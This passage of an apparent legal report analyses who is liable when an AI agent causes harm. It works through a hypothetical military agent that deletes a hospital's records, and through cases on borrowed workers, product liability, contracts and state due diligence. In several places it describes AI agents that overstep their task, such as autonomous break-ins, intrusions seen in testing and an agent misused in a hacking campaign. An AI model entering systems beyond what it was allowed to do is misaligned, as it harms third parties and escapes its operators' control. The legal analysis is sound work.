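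On appeal, CACI argued that the judge's answer might have led jurors to treat its power to hire, fire or discipline staff as enough. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, saying the answer plainly referred to power over the interrogation work. Their reading is close to the Dutch Supreme Court's view that organic command over soldiers does not establish control over what they do.

There was good evidence that CACI had power over the interrogators' work. Its site manager, Dan Porvaznik, vetted the interrogators, watched quite a few interrogations and sometimes reviewed the plans for them. He testified that he would have stopped any interrogation in which he saw physical abuse. A CACI interrogator understood that Porvaznik reported mainly to a company employee in Virginia. The interrogators had been at the prison for only a few weeks when the abuse began, too short a time for their ties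 to CACI to weaken much. The army supervised the interrogators badly, and they directed military police even though the official structure did not allow it.

The Fourth Circuit drew its test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. The Restatement assigns liability to whichever employer was better placed to prevent the injury, and notes that courts sometimes hold both liable. A supplier of lent workers therefore needs more than a contract putting them under the customer's command to avoid liability. If the supplier's own manager is on site checking their work, a jury may well believe the manager's testimony over the organization chart.

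### How the verdict fell

The men lost their verdict a few months later for a reason unrelated to control. Over the years they had dropped their ordinary tort claims, which allege civil wrongs under state law. Their only remaining claims were under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims about violations of international law in US federal courts. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in Cisco Systems v. Doe that courts may not create new claims under the statute. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the court preserved at most claims that correspond to three eighteenth-century wrongs: piracy, violations of safe conducts and infringements of ambassadors' rights.

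The three men replied that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy. The appeal judges had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But on 28 August, in the Fourth Circuit's second *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* decision of 2026, the same panel withdrew its March judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the men can technically sue again, but they would need another legal basis for a claim about events in 2003.

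The March judgment's account of borrowed servants no longer binds any court, but it may still be persuasive because it applied older case law and the August order contains no criticism of it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* reports that Quattlebaum's dissent in March was about whether the statute covered events in Iraq and allowed a conspiracy claim. As a foreign claimant, the hospital might once have tried to sue an American developer under the same statute, but after Cisco it would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

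### From workers to software

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the defendant, and an AI agent cannot commit one because the law does not treat it as a person. Often this will not matter. If an employee of the integrator carelessly set the network permissions too wide, the integrator is vicariously liable for that employee's carelessness, and the hospital can make its claim without addressing the legal status of software.

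The difficulty comes when nobody was careless. Suppose a private firm had run the agent instead of an army crew, its staff had tested and supervised it sensibly, and the agent had still wiped the server. Traditional vicarious liability gives the hospital nothing, so it would have to ask the court to treat the agent as if it were a worker. Lord Phillips's five reasons support this fairly well against the firm that ran the agent, and less well against the developer:

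| Reason to make an employer pay | Firm running the agent | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Money and insurance | Often | Often, but for the errors of many customers' agents |
| Work on its behalf | Yes | Not directly; it sells access to the model |
| Part of its business | Yes | Supplying models is, mapping networks is not |
| Creation of the risk | It set the task | It trained the model |
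| Control | It directs what the agent does | It influences how the agent does it |

The last row shows why the old crane test would be a poor guide. The harbour board stayed liable because it, not the borrower, could direct how its driver worked. Applied to software, that test would tend to spare the firm that chose the task and hold the developer liable, even though the developer had never heard of the hospital. Rix's approach fits better. It would make the operator liable because the agent was doing the operator's work, and would add the developer only if it took a real part in that work, for example by running the agent for the customer.

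In the few decided cases, courts have not needed to treat software as an employee. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a US court allowed a claim that Workday itself, rather than the AI software it sells for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent.

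A claimant can also sue a company over its own conduct. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If the state proves this, its case will not depend on whether a model resembles an employee.

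### Whether a control test rewards neglect

Suppose two firms run the same agent. One has an engineer watch it, logs every command and keeps a stop button within reach. The other gives the agent an administrator password and leaves it unsupervised over the weekend. If liability depends on control, the second firm has the better defence, so both firms have a reason to supervise less.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives a reason to take this objection seriously. It argues that monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work for software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A careful firm may therefore have little control over its agent, while a negligent firm can plausibly claim that nobody could have controlled the agent.

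Private law partly answers the objection, because it generally considers whether a company had the right to control, not only whether it used that right. The CACI jury had to decide whether the company had the power to control the interrogations. The firm that went home for the weekend could have watched its agent and stopped it, so it gains little by having failed to do so. Private law is stricter here than the Dutch Supreme Court's test for states, under which an unused power to prevent the act is not enough. But a firm could still escape responsibility by never acquiring the power, for instance by choosing an agent that nobody can interrupt.

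Strict liability, or liability without fault, would close that gap. The operator would pay for the harm its agent caused regardless of how much it controlled the agent, so it would gain nothing from neglect. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open question, and warns that it would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That is a real drawback, but if no insurer will cover the risk that a firm's agent breaks into hospitals, perhaps the firm should not be running it. A more serious weakness is that the operator usually cannot fix the model, so holding only operators liable would put too little pressure on the developer, which can fix it.

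Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, made a less drastic proposal in 2024, arguing that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it uses an AI agent in place of a human. A court would compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person doing the same job. A human analyst who was told to map a militia's network and wiped a hospital's records would have been careless, so the firm would be liable if its agent did the same, even if the firm had supervised it well.

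Stan (2026), like Weil, notes in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the test break-ins. This approach would remove the oddity that the law is less clear when an agent does the same thing. The human standard is harder to apply where no person does comparable work. For example, an agent that probes thousands of servers an hour may make a rare mistake that no human analyst would have had the chance to make.

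For ordinary tasks, the human standard seems the better rule, because firms could not reduce their liability by automating but would also not have to pay for accidents that a careful person could not have avoided. Strict liability is easier to justify for dangerous work that has no human equivalent, which may include autonomous hacking tests on a live network.

### Laws that leave control aside

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write the new rules into national law. The 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

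A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. As *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, a court must take account of the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for harm caused by what an agent learned after it was sold. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

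In the hospital's case, the integrator would be the manufacturer of the product and the developer would be the maker of a component. The crew would normally be neither. But the hospital could not claim under the directive, even if it were in an EU country, because only human beings can do so and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because doctors no longer had her records could claim if she could show that a defect in the agent caused the injury.

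Control still matters under the directive. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from something still within its control, such as a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. This is fair to a company that no longer controls its product, but it also gives manufacturers some reason to give up control early.

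A narrower California law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not by itself make anyone liable. The hospital would still need to show that the defendant owed it a duty and breached that duty, and the defendant could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. If the hospital sued the developer in California, the developer could point to the wide permissions the integrator gave the agent, but could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own.

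In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, regardless of how closely that person supervised the system. A contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it.

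Suppose a firm's purchasing agent orders 10,000 routers when the firm needed ten. The model law attributes the order to the firm, but the seller may not rely on it if the firm could not reasonably have expected such an order and the seller knew or should have known this. A seller would probably have trouble enforcing such an order against a dental practice, for example. The rule is sensible, but it applies only between parties who are dealing with each other, and the hospital had no agreement with anyone in the chain.

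### Finding out which agent acted

All these rules assume that the claimant can link the harm to somebody's agent. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. A mapping service says it only passed on data, and nobody recognises the agent that authorised one of the connections.

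The paper separates two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human being, as banks must do when they verify their customers' identities. "Thick" identification distinguishes agents from one another, so that the law can penalise the right one and not a copy that did nothing wrong.

Thin identification is usually enough for a damages claim, and sometimes the claimant needs even less. The men in the CACI case did not have to prove which interrogator had dealt with them. Some interrogators' identities remained secret, but this did not defeat the claim, because every member of a conspiracy is liable for what any member does. Similarly, if one firm ran all seventeen copies, the victim could sue the firm without knowing which copy broke in. Identifying the agent becomes important when several companies' agents worked together and each company blames the others.

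*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, to solve both problems. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and the AI system in charge could give other agents limited permission to act for it. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

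Thick identification is supposed to result from financial incentives. An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own that power. The systems running the A-corp would therefore have a reason to share authority only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid wrongs that would cost the A-corp its assets. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. The argument for thin identification does not depend on this prediction about how future systems would respond to incentives.

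The certificate would work well for contracts, since a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that does not show one. It would work less well for break-ins, because an agent entering a hospital's server with a stolen password does not need to identify itself. Investigators might still trace the agent through the A-corp's purchases of computing power. Even after identifying the A-corp, the hospital would recover almost none of its €2 million loss if the company owned only €10,000 and its owners had taken reasonable care.

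*Law at the Speed of AI* would instead register each agent as an object belonging to an existing person or company, with rules that software checks before the agent acts and a way to revoke the agent's authority. This avoids creating companies without assets, because the hospital would find a registered owner that already has some. But the paper lists agents outside the framework among its limits, and an operator planning to break the law would have little reason to register.

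## What contracts along the supply chain can change

Before the hospital lost its records, State A had signed a contract with the integrator, and the integrator had signed one with the developer. Such contracts usually settle who pays if something goes wrong and who may configure, update or stop the agent. They can shift a loss from one signatory to another, but they cannot remove the hospital's claim, because the hospital did not sign them. If the integrator's carelessness caused the deletion, the integrator owes the hospital damages even if State A has promised to cover them. The promise only lets the integrator try to recover the money from State A.

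A contract cannot relieve a state of its responsibility under international law either. State A could make the integrator promise to answer for everything the agent does, but the conduct of the soldiers who ran the agent would still be attributed to State A.

Contracts matter to attribution mainly as evidence. A court can learn something about who had power over the agent from a clause that lets the integrator change the agent's permissions remotely, but not from a clause that makes State A pay for accidents.

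### The transfer of command over Dutchbat

The Dutch courts came to treat the Netherlands' transfer of command over Dutchbat in much this way. In 2008 the transfer was almost enough to decide the Nuhanović case. By 2017 it created only a presumption that the UN had control. That presumption no longer held once the Dutch government had helped decide on the evacuation, even though nobody had amended the transfer and Dutchbat was still formally a UN force.

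A clause giving State A "full control" of the agent could set a similar starting point. But the clause would not protect the integrator from a claim that it widened the network permissions, if logs showed that its engineers had done so the night before the mapping.

The transfer of command, however, changed who gave Dutchbat its daily orders, so it was good evidence of who was in charge. A clause that merely declares the operator responsible doesn't change what anyone does, so a court should give it much less weight. CACI's contract put its interrogators under military direction, but a jury still found that the company had power over their work.

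### What developers' standard terms contain

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to follow its usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use its models. Customers must judge whether the outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and are responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking these rules or that someone is attacking the service, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes.

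The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that authorised, paid use of its service infringed someone's intellectual property, and will pay any judgment. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar promise to customers who build on its models, except those who knew or should have known of the infringement. Both promises cover intellectual property claims, so neither would help an integrator whose agent had wiped a server.

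In return, Anthropic's customers must defend it against claims related to their inputs, or to use that violates the usage policy. "Inputs" covers anything the customer or its users submit to the model. If the developer in the hospital's case used the same wording, it could argue that the order to map a network was an input, so the integrator must pay for any claim the hospital brings against the developer. The integrator could reply that the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own violation of the law. Whether the developer violated the law by ignoring earlier intrusions would depend on what duties it had.

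Outside the indemnities, Anthropic's terms also cap what either side can recover from the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They exclude indirect losses, including lost data. An integrator that had paid €50,000 in fees and then €2 million to the hospital could therefore recover at most €50,000 from the developer, and possibly nothing. The cap also covers claims for negligence and strict product liability, but it does not bind the hospital, which could still sue the developer for the full €2 million.

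These clauses differ considerably in what they show about control. The table adds one that an integrator might plausibly write into its own contract.

| Clause | Value as evidence of control |
|---|---|
| Only the integrator may change network permissions | Strong, for harm that those permissions made possible |
| The developer may suspend access | Fairly strong, if the developer could see the misuse in time |
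| The customer decides where people review outputs | Fairly strong evidence that the customer controlled supervision |
| The customer must follow a usage policy | Weak, unless the developer can enforce it |
| The customer is responsible for all account activity | Weak; it does not show who did what |
| Indemnities and liability caps | None |

The suspension clause would matter more in private law than in a case against a state, because an unused power to stop the agent would not meet the Dutch Supreme Court's test.

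### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over a usage policy reached two American courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

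In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude, so that the law would be the only limit on what the Pentagon did with it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

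Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic said this cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

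On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely, but the court had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November.

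These rulings are useful for attribution because each court described Anthropic's power over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it. The usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

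The D.C. Circuit emphasised training, noting that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such episode, in which a health agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The court also responded to the point that Anthropic has no remote off switch. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), so it will need new versions, and Anthropic will have trained each of them.

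Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic strongly influences how Claude responds in general but takes no part in what the Pentagon does with Claude on a given day. If the Pentagon's copy of Claude had deleted a hospital's records, Lin's findings would make it hard to argue that Anthropic controlled the deletion.

But neither court was deciding who answers for harm. The D.C. Circuit applied a statute about the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and it held that the person's motive was irrelevant. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute required subversive and deceptive conduct, which would not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

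One arrangement the two sides discussed would have given Anthropic much more control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If the contract had included this and Anthropic had approved a particular strike by telephone, it would have helped decide on that strike, much as the Dutch government helped decide on the evacuation. Victims could have cited the call as evidence of control over a specific act, which an unenforceable usage policy cannot provide.

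A developer can also have much more control over some uses of its AI than others under the same usage policy. During the 2025 hacking campaign, Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing with its agent and close their accounts, but it can do neither on the Pentagon's systems. A court that read only the usage policy would miss this difference.

After these rulings, the military mostly decides how it uses a supplied model. Lin noted that nobody disputed that a supplier may refuse to sell without restrictions, or that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the government exclude such a supplier from other contractors' work for the Pentagon. Henderson warned that this leaves the next supplier to choose between accepting the government's terms and risking the same treatment. A supplier's terms may therefore restrain a private customer more effectively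 than they restrain a powerful government.

After an interim ruling in April, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported. This position would make it awkward for the United States to blame a supplier for what American soldiers did with its model.

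### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns some duties by role, and a contract can change those duties only slightly. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. In this report's terms, the integrator is normally the provider of the finished system and the operator is the deployer. The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, such as giving integrators the technical information they need.

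The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and do not apply yet. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Deployers will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

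Article 25 of the Act makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that bought a general-purpose office assistant and used it to rank job applicants would fall under the last of these. It would take on the provider's duties for the new use, while the original provider would only have to cooperate and share information. The original provider can avoid handing over documentation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

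The Act expressly allows contracts to allocate duties differently only when a firm has put its own name on the system, not when it has modified the system or changed its purpose. So an integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, even if the contract says somebody else is.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most integrators that adjust a large model for a customer would use far less, so the original developer would keep its duties.

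The Act would give the hospital limited help. It excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, an exclusion that probably covers State A's agent, and it gives victims no claim for damages. If a private firm had run a civilian version of the agent, though, the hospital could use a breach of the Act as evidence that the firm had been careless, and the logs as evidence of what the agent did.

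### What protects American military contractors

American military suppliers have a defence that depends partly on what the government specified. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea and its co-pilot had drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

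1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government has to weigh safety against military performance when it chooses a design. If juries could make suppliers pay damages for that choice, the juries would be second-guessing the government, and suppliers would pass the cost on to it.

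Some lower courts later extended the protection to nearly everything a contractor did under military command in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this extension in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Fluor, a military contractor, had employed a man who carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. Winston Hencely, an American soldier severely injured in the attack, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

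By six votes to three, the court held that federal law did not block the claim. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that the *Boyle* defence applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing the claim is about. Hencely was suing over conduct that the military had not authorised and that went against its instructions. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), says the ruling replaced a categorical rule with an inquiry into specific conduct. The Dutch courts made a similar change when they stopped asking who commanded Dutchbat in general and asked who controlled each act.

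The ruling did not find Fluor negligent. It removed a defence that would have ended the case before anyone examined Fluor's conduct.

Suppose State A were the United States, and the hospital sued the integrator under the law of an American state. If the army had specified the wide network permissions after the integrator warned it of the risk, the integrator would have a good *Boyle* defence. If the army had asked only for "a network mapping agent" and the integrator had chosen the permissions itself, *Hencely* suggests the claim could proceed, even though the agent ran on a battlefield under military command.

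The developer is in a weaker position. It trained its model for the general market, so the army probably did not approve precise specifications for it. The developer had seen similar intrusions in its tests, and if it did not tell the army, it would fail the third condition as well. An "all lawful uses" clause would not count as a precise specification, because it covers how the model may be used, not how it is designed.

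### A clause that puts all risk on the operator

Finally, suppose State A had signed a contract with this clause: "The operator bears all risk arising from the use of the agent and will indemnify the integrator and the developer against any claim."

If the hospital sued the integrator and won €2 million, the integrator would pay the hospital and then claim the money from State A. State A could object that the clause should not cover the integrator's own carelessness in setting the permissions. Courts in many countries read such clauses narrowly and often refuse to enforce them for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. This should particularly worry the developer, which knew of earlier intrusions and could have cut off access. For claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person.

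Even an enforceable indemnity offers little protection if the party that gave it cannot be sued or cannot pay. State A may claim immunity from the integrator's lawsuit. A private security firm with €10,000 in the bank would have no immunity, but the integrator would still bear nearly the whole loss unless it had required the firm to buy insurance.

The clause would not affect the hospital's claim against State A. It is a promise about money, not an admission that the deletion was State A's act, so the hospital would still have to prove attribution and breach. State A could not point to the UN commander and argue that the UN was the real operator under the contract, because the UN did not sign it.

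A court could therefore attribute the deletion to the UN alone, and State A might still have to reimburse the integrator for the whole €2 million. If the contract instead put all the risk on the integrator, State A would still be responsible to the hospital's state for any wrongful acts by its soldiers.

The hospital's lawyers would probably find the technical annex more useful than the indemnity. If the annex let only the integrator change the network permissions and required State A to request changes in writing, the integrator would have trouble arguing that the army had chosen to let its agent into the hospital. If State A held the administrator password and had received a written warning about the default settings, the integrator could argue that State A had knowingly accepted them.

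## Answering for a failure to prevent the harm

Even if a court attributes the deletion to the UN alone, State A may have to answer for its own inaction. Officials in State A's capital could have suspended the agent but did not. State A never lent those officials to the UN, so their inaction is State A's conduct under Article 4 of the 2001 text. The hospital's state would have to show that State A had a duty to prevent the harm and did too little to meet it, but not that State A controlled the crew.

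A duty of due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps against harm caused by others. Its content varies from rule to rule, but courts generally ask whether the state knew or should have known of the danger, whether it was able to act, and whether it took reasonable steps.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or had at least colluded with Yugoslavia in laying them, but could prove neither. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that the minelayers "remain unknown" but held Albania responsible for the explosions because it had known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

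The court derived the duty to warn from general principles, including humanity and a state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania's lawyer accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time, so the case depended on what Albania knew.

Britain had to prove that Albania knew, because Albania's control over its waters did not prove this or shift the burden of proof. But a state that controls a place usually holds the evidence of what happened there, so the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

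There was plenty of indirect evidence. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The court's experts calculated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the coast. In a test the experts ran on a moonless night in January 1949, observers at an Albanian lookout point clearly saw and heard a blacked-out ship sail past. Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. When the British navy swept the channel in November, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines laid in its waters.

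The court then considered whether Albania had time to warn the ships. If the minelayers had finished the night before, Albania might not have been able to notify all shipping. But its lookouts reported the British warships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania had enough time to warn those ships and did nothing.

A claimant could use this reasoning against a state that runs an AI agent, because the state controls the machines and the logs much as Albania controlled its coast. A court should not presume that State A knew of the intrusion merely because the agent ran on State A's equipment, but it could infer knowledge if the agent's control panel showed every server the agent entered and State A's officials had the panel open all afternoon.

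### Serbia and the duty to prevent genocide

In Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), the court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide. This was the first time one country had sued another under the Genocide Convention, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007).

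According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. A state breaches this duty only if genocide is actually committed and the state manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing it.

Serbia could act because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, with whom it had close political, military and financial links. The duty to prevent therefore extended to people Serbia did not control. The authorities in Belgrade may not have known that genocide was certain, but they "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the enclave. Serbia claimed it had been powerless, but it could not show that it had tried to stop the killings.

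Serbia was therefore responsible for its inaction, though not for the killings. To make a similar argument, the hospital's state needs a rule that obliges State A to act. The Genocide Convention contains such a rule for genocide, but no treaty contains one for AI agents that delete data.

### Regulating private companies

The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change gives the most detailed recent account of due diligence. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one was unanimous, and the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be particularly influential (*ICJ advisory opinion on states climate related obligations*).

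Private companies cause much of the pollution, and some governments argued that companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The court replied that this question does not arise, because a state has to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction. If it fails to, a court attributes to the state its own failure to regulate, not the companies' emissions.

The court also said that diligence requires a state to have suitable laws and enforce them, look for the scientific information it needs, assess risks in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other states. The standard becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely or more serious and as knowledge improves. The court expects more of states with greater resources.

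If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government would not answer for a break-in by a private developer's agent, but it might answer for having no rules on how developers test agents that can hack. However, the opinion concerns environmental harm, which states have accepted a duty to prevent for decades. The court traced that duty partly to the Corfu Channel case, whose principle is not limited to the environment, but governments disagree about whether a binding duty of this kind exists for computer networks. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. The court also gave little guidance on how strictly a state must regulate, and according to a commentary from the University of Auckland, it gave relatively little attention to private actors.

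### How much latitude people deserve under pressure

The relatives in the Dutch litigation relied partly on the Genocide Convention, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that individuals could not directly invoke the convention's duty to prevent genocide, because the convention does not specify what a state must do. They therefore had to rely on the Dutch duty of care, which incorporates the rights to life and humane treatment.

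The Netherlands argued that the court should consider only what Dutchbat's command actually knew. The court rejected this argument, though doing so made little difference on the facts. On the evening of 12 July, a refugee representative had asked Major Franken to stop the evacuation because the refugees were not safe from the Bosnian Serbs. By the next morning, a private had reported seeing an execution.

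The court relied on Finogenov v. Russia, a 2011 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, to decide what Dutchbat could reasonably have done. Under that judgment, the duty to protect life must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. Judges must allow for the unpredictability of human behavior and for officials' need to set priorities with limited resources. This latitude helped the Netherlands over the buses, but it did not excuse Dutchbat's failure to offer the men in the compound a choice.

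Finogenov arose from the siege of a Moscow theatre in October 2002. Chechen militants had taken hundreds of people hostage, and after more than two days Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into the building and stormed it. More than 120 hostages died. The European court gave Russia considerable latitude over the decision to storm the theatre and use the gas, but it found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue and medical care badly. The authorities had had time to prepare for many casualties.

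That distinction is useful for AI agents because people make many of the important decisions about an agent long before it acts. A soldier at a checkpoint may be frightened and have only seconds to decide, but a procurement officer who accepts an integrator's default permissions months before the mission has neither excuse. The officer deserves some allowance for a limited budget and for being unable to predict every server the agent will connect to, but not the latitude that courts give people under fire.

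State A's best counterargument is that the decision to deploy an agent can itself be urgent. If a militia is about to shut down a city's power supply, an army may have to deploy an agent that it has tested for only a day. A court should take that into account, but it should not accept the more general argument that the agent itself had to act fast. A court should be lenient with a crew member who has four seconds to react to an unfamiliar address on the screen. But whoever in State A chose a system that gives its crew only four seconds probably had weeks to consider that choice.

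### Duties before deployment

The duties that Boutin thinks a state can breach before it deploys an AI system rest on three groups of rules:

- The Geneva Conventions require states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. Armies already train soldiers for this purpose, and Boutin would apply the same duty to the training of algorithms.
- Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
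- Human rights treaties require states to protect people within their jurisdiction. This covers technology that nobody first developed for military use.

The scope of Article 36 matters in the hospital case because a network-mapping agent is not obviously a weapon. Boutin argues that the article also covers other military AI as a means or method of warfare. This is plausible for an agent that enters enemy computers, but less so for software that schedules fuel deliveries. If State A is a party to the protocol and Boutin is right, its lawyers should have asked what the agent would do when its route to a militia's network ran through a civilian server.

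According to Boutin, a state should test any AI system it buys, assess its risks, audit it, and keep monitoring it after deployment. A seller's trade secrets do not excuse the state from these checks.

Her most ambitious proposal is "compliance-by-design", under which a state must build its legal obligations into a system from the start. She admits that programmers may be unable to code some rules, such as proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a system cannot comply by itself, the state has to involve people sufficiently or stop developing it. On her account, a state that carries on after learning that its system cannot comply has already failed in its duty.

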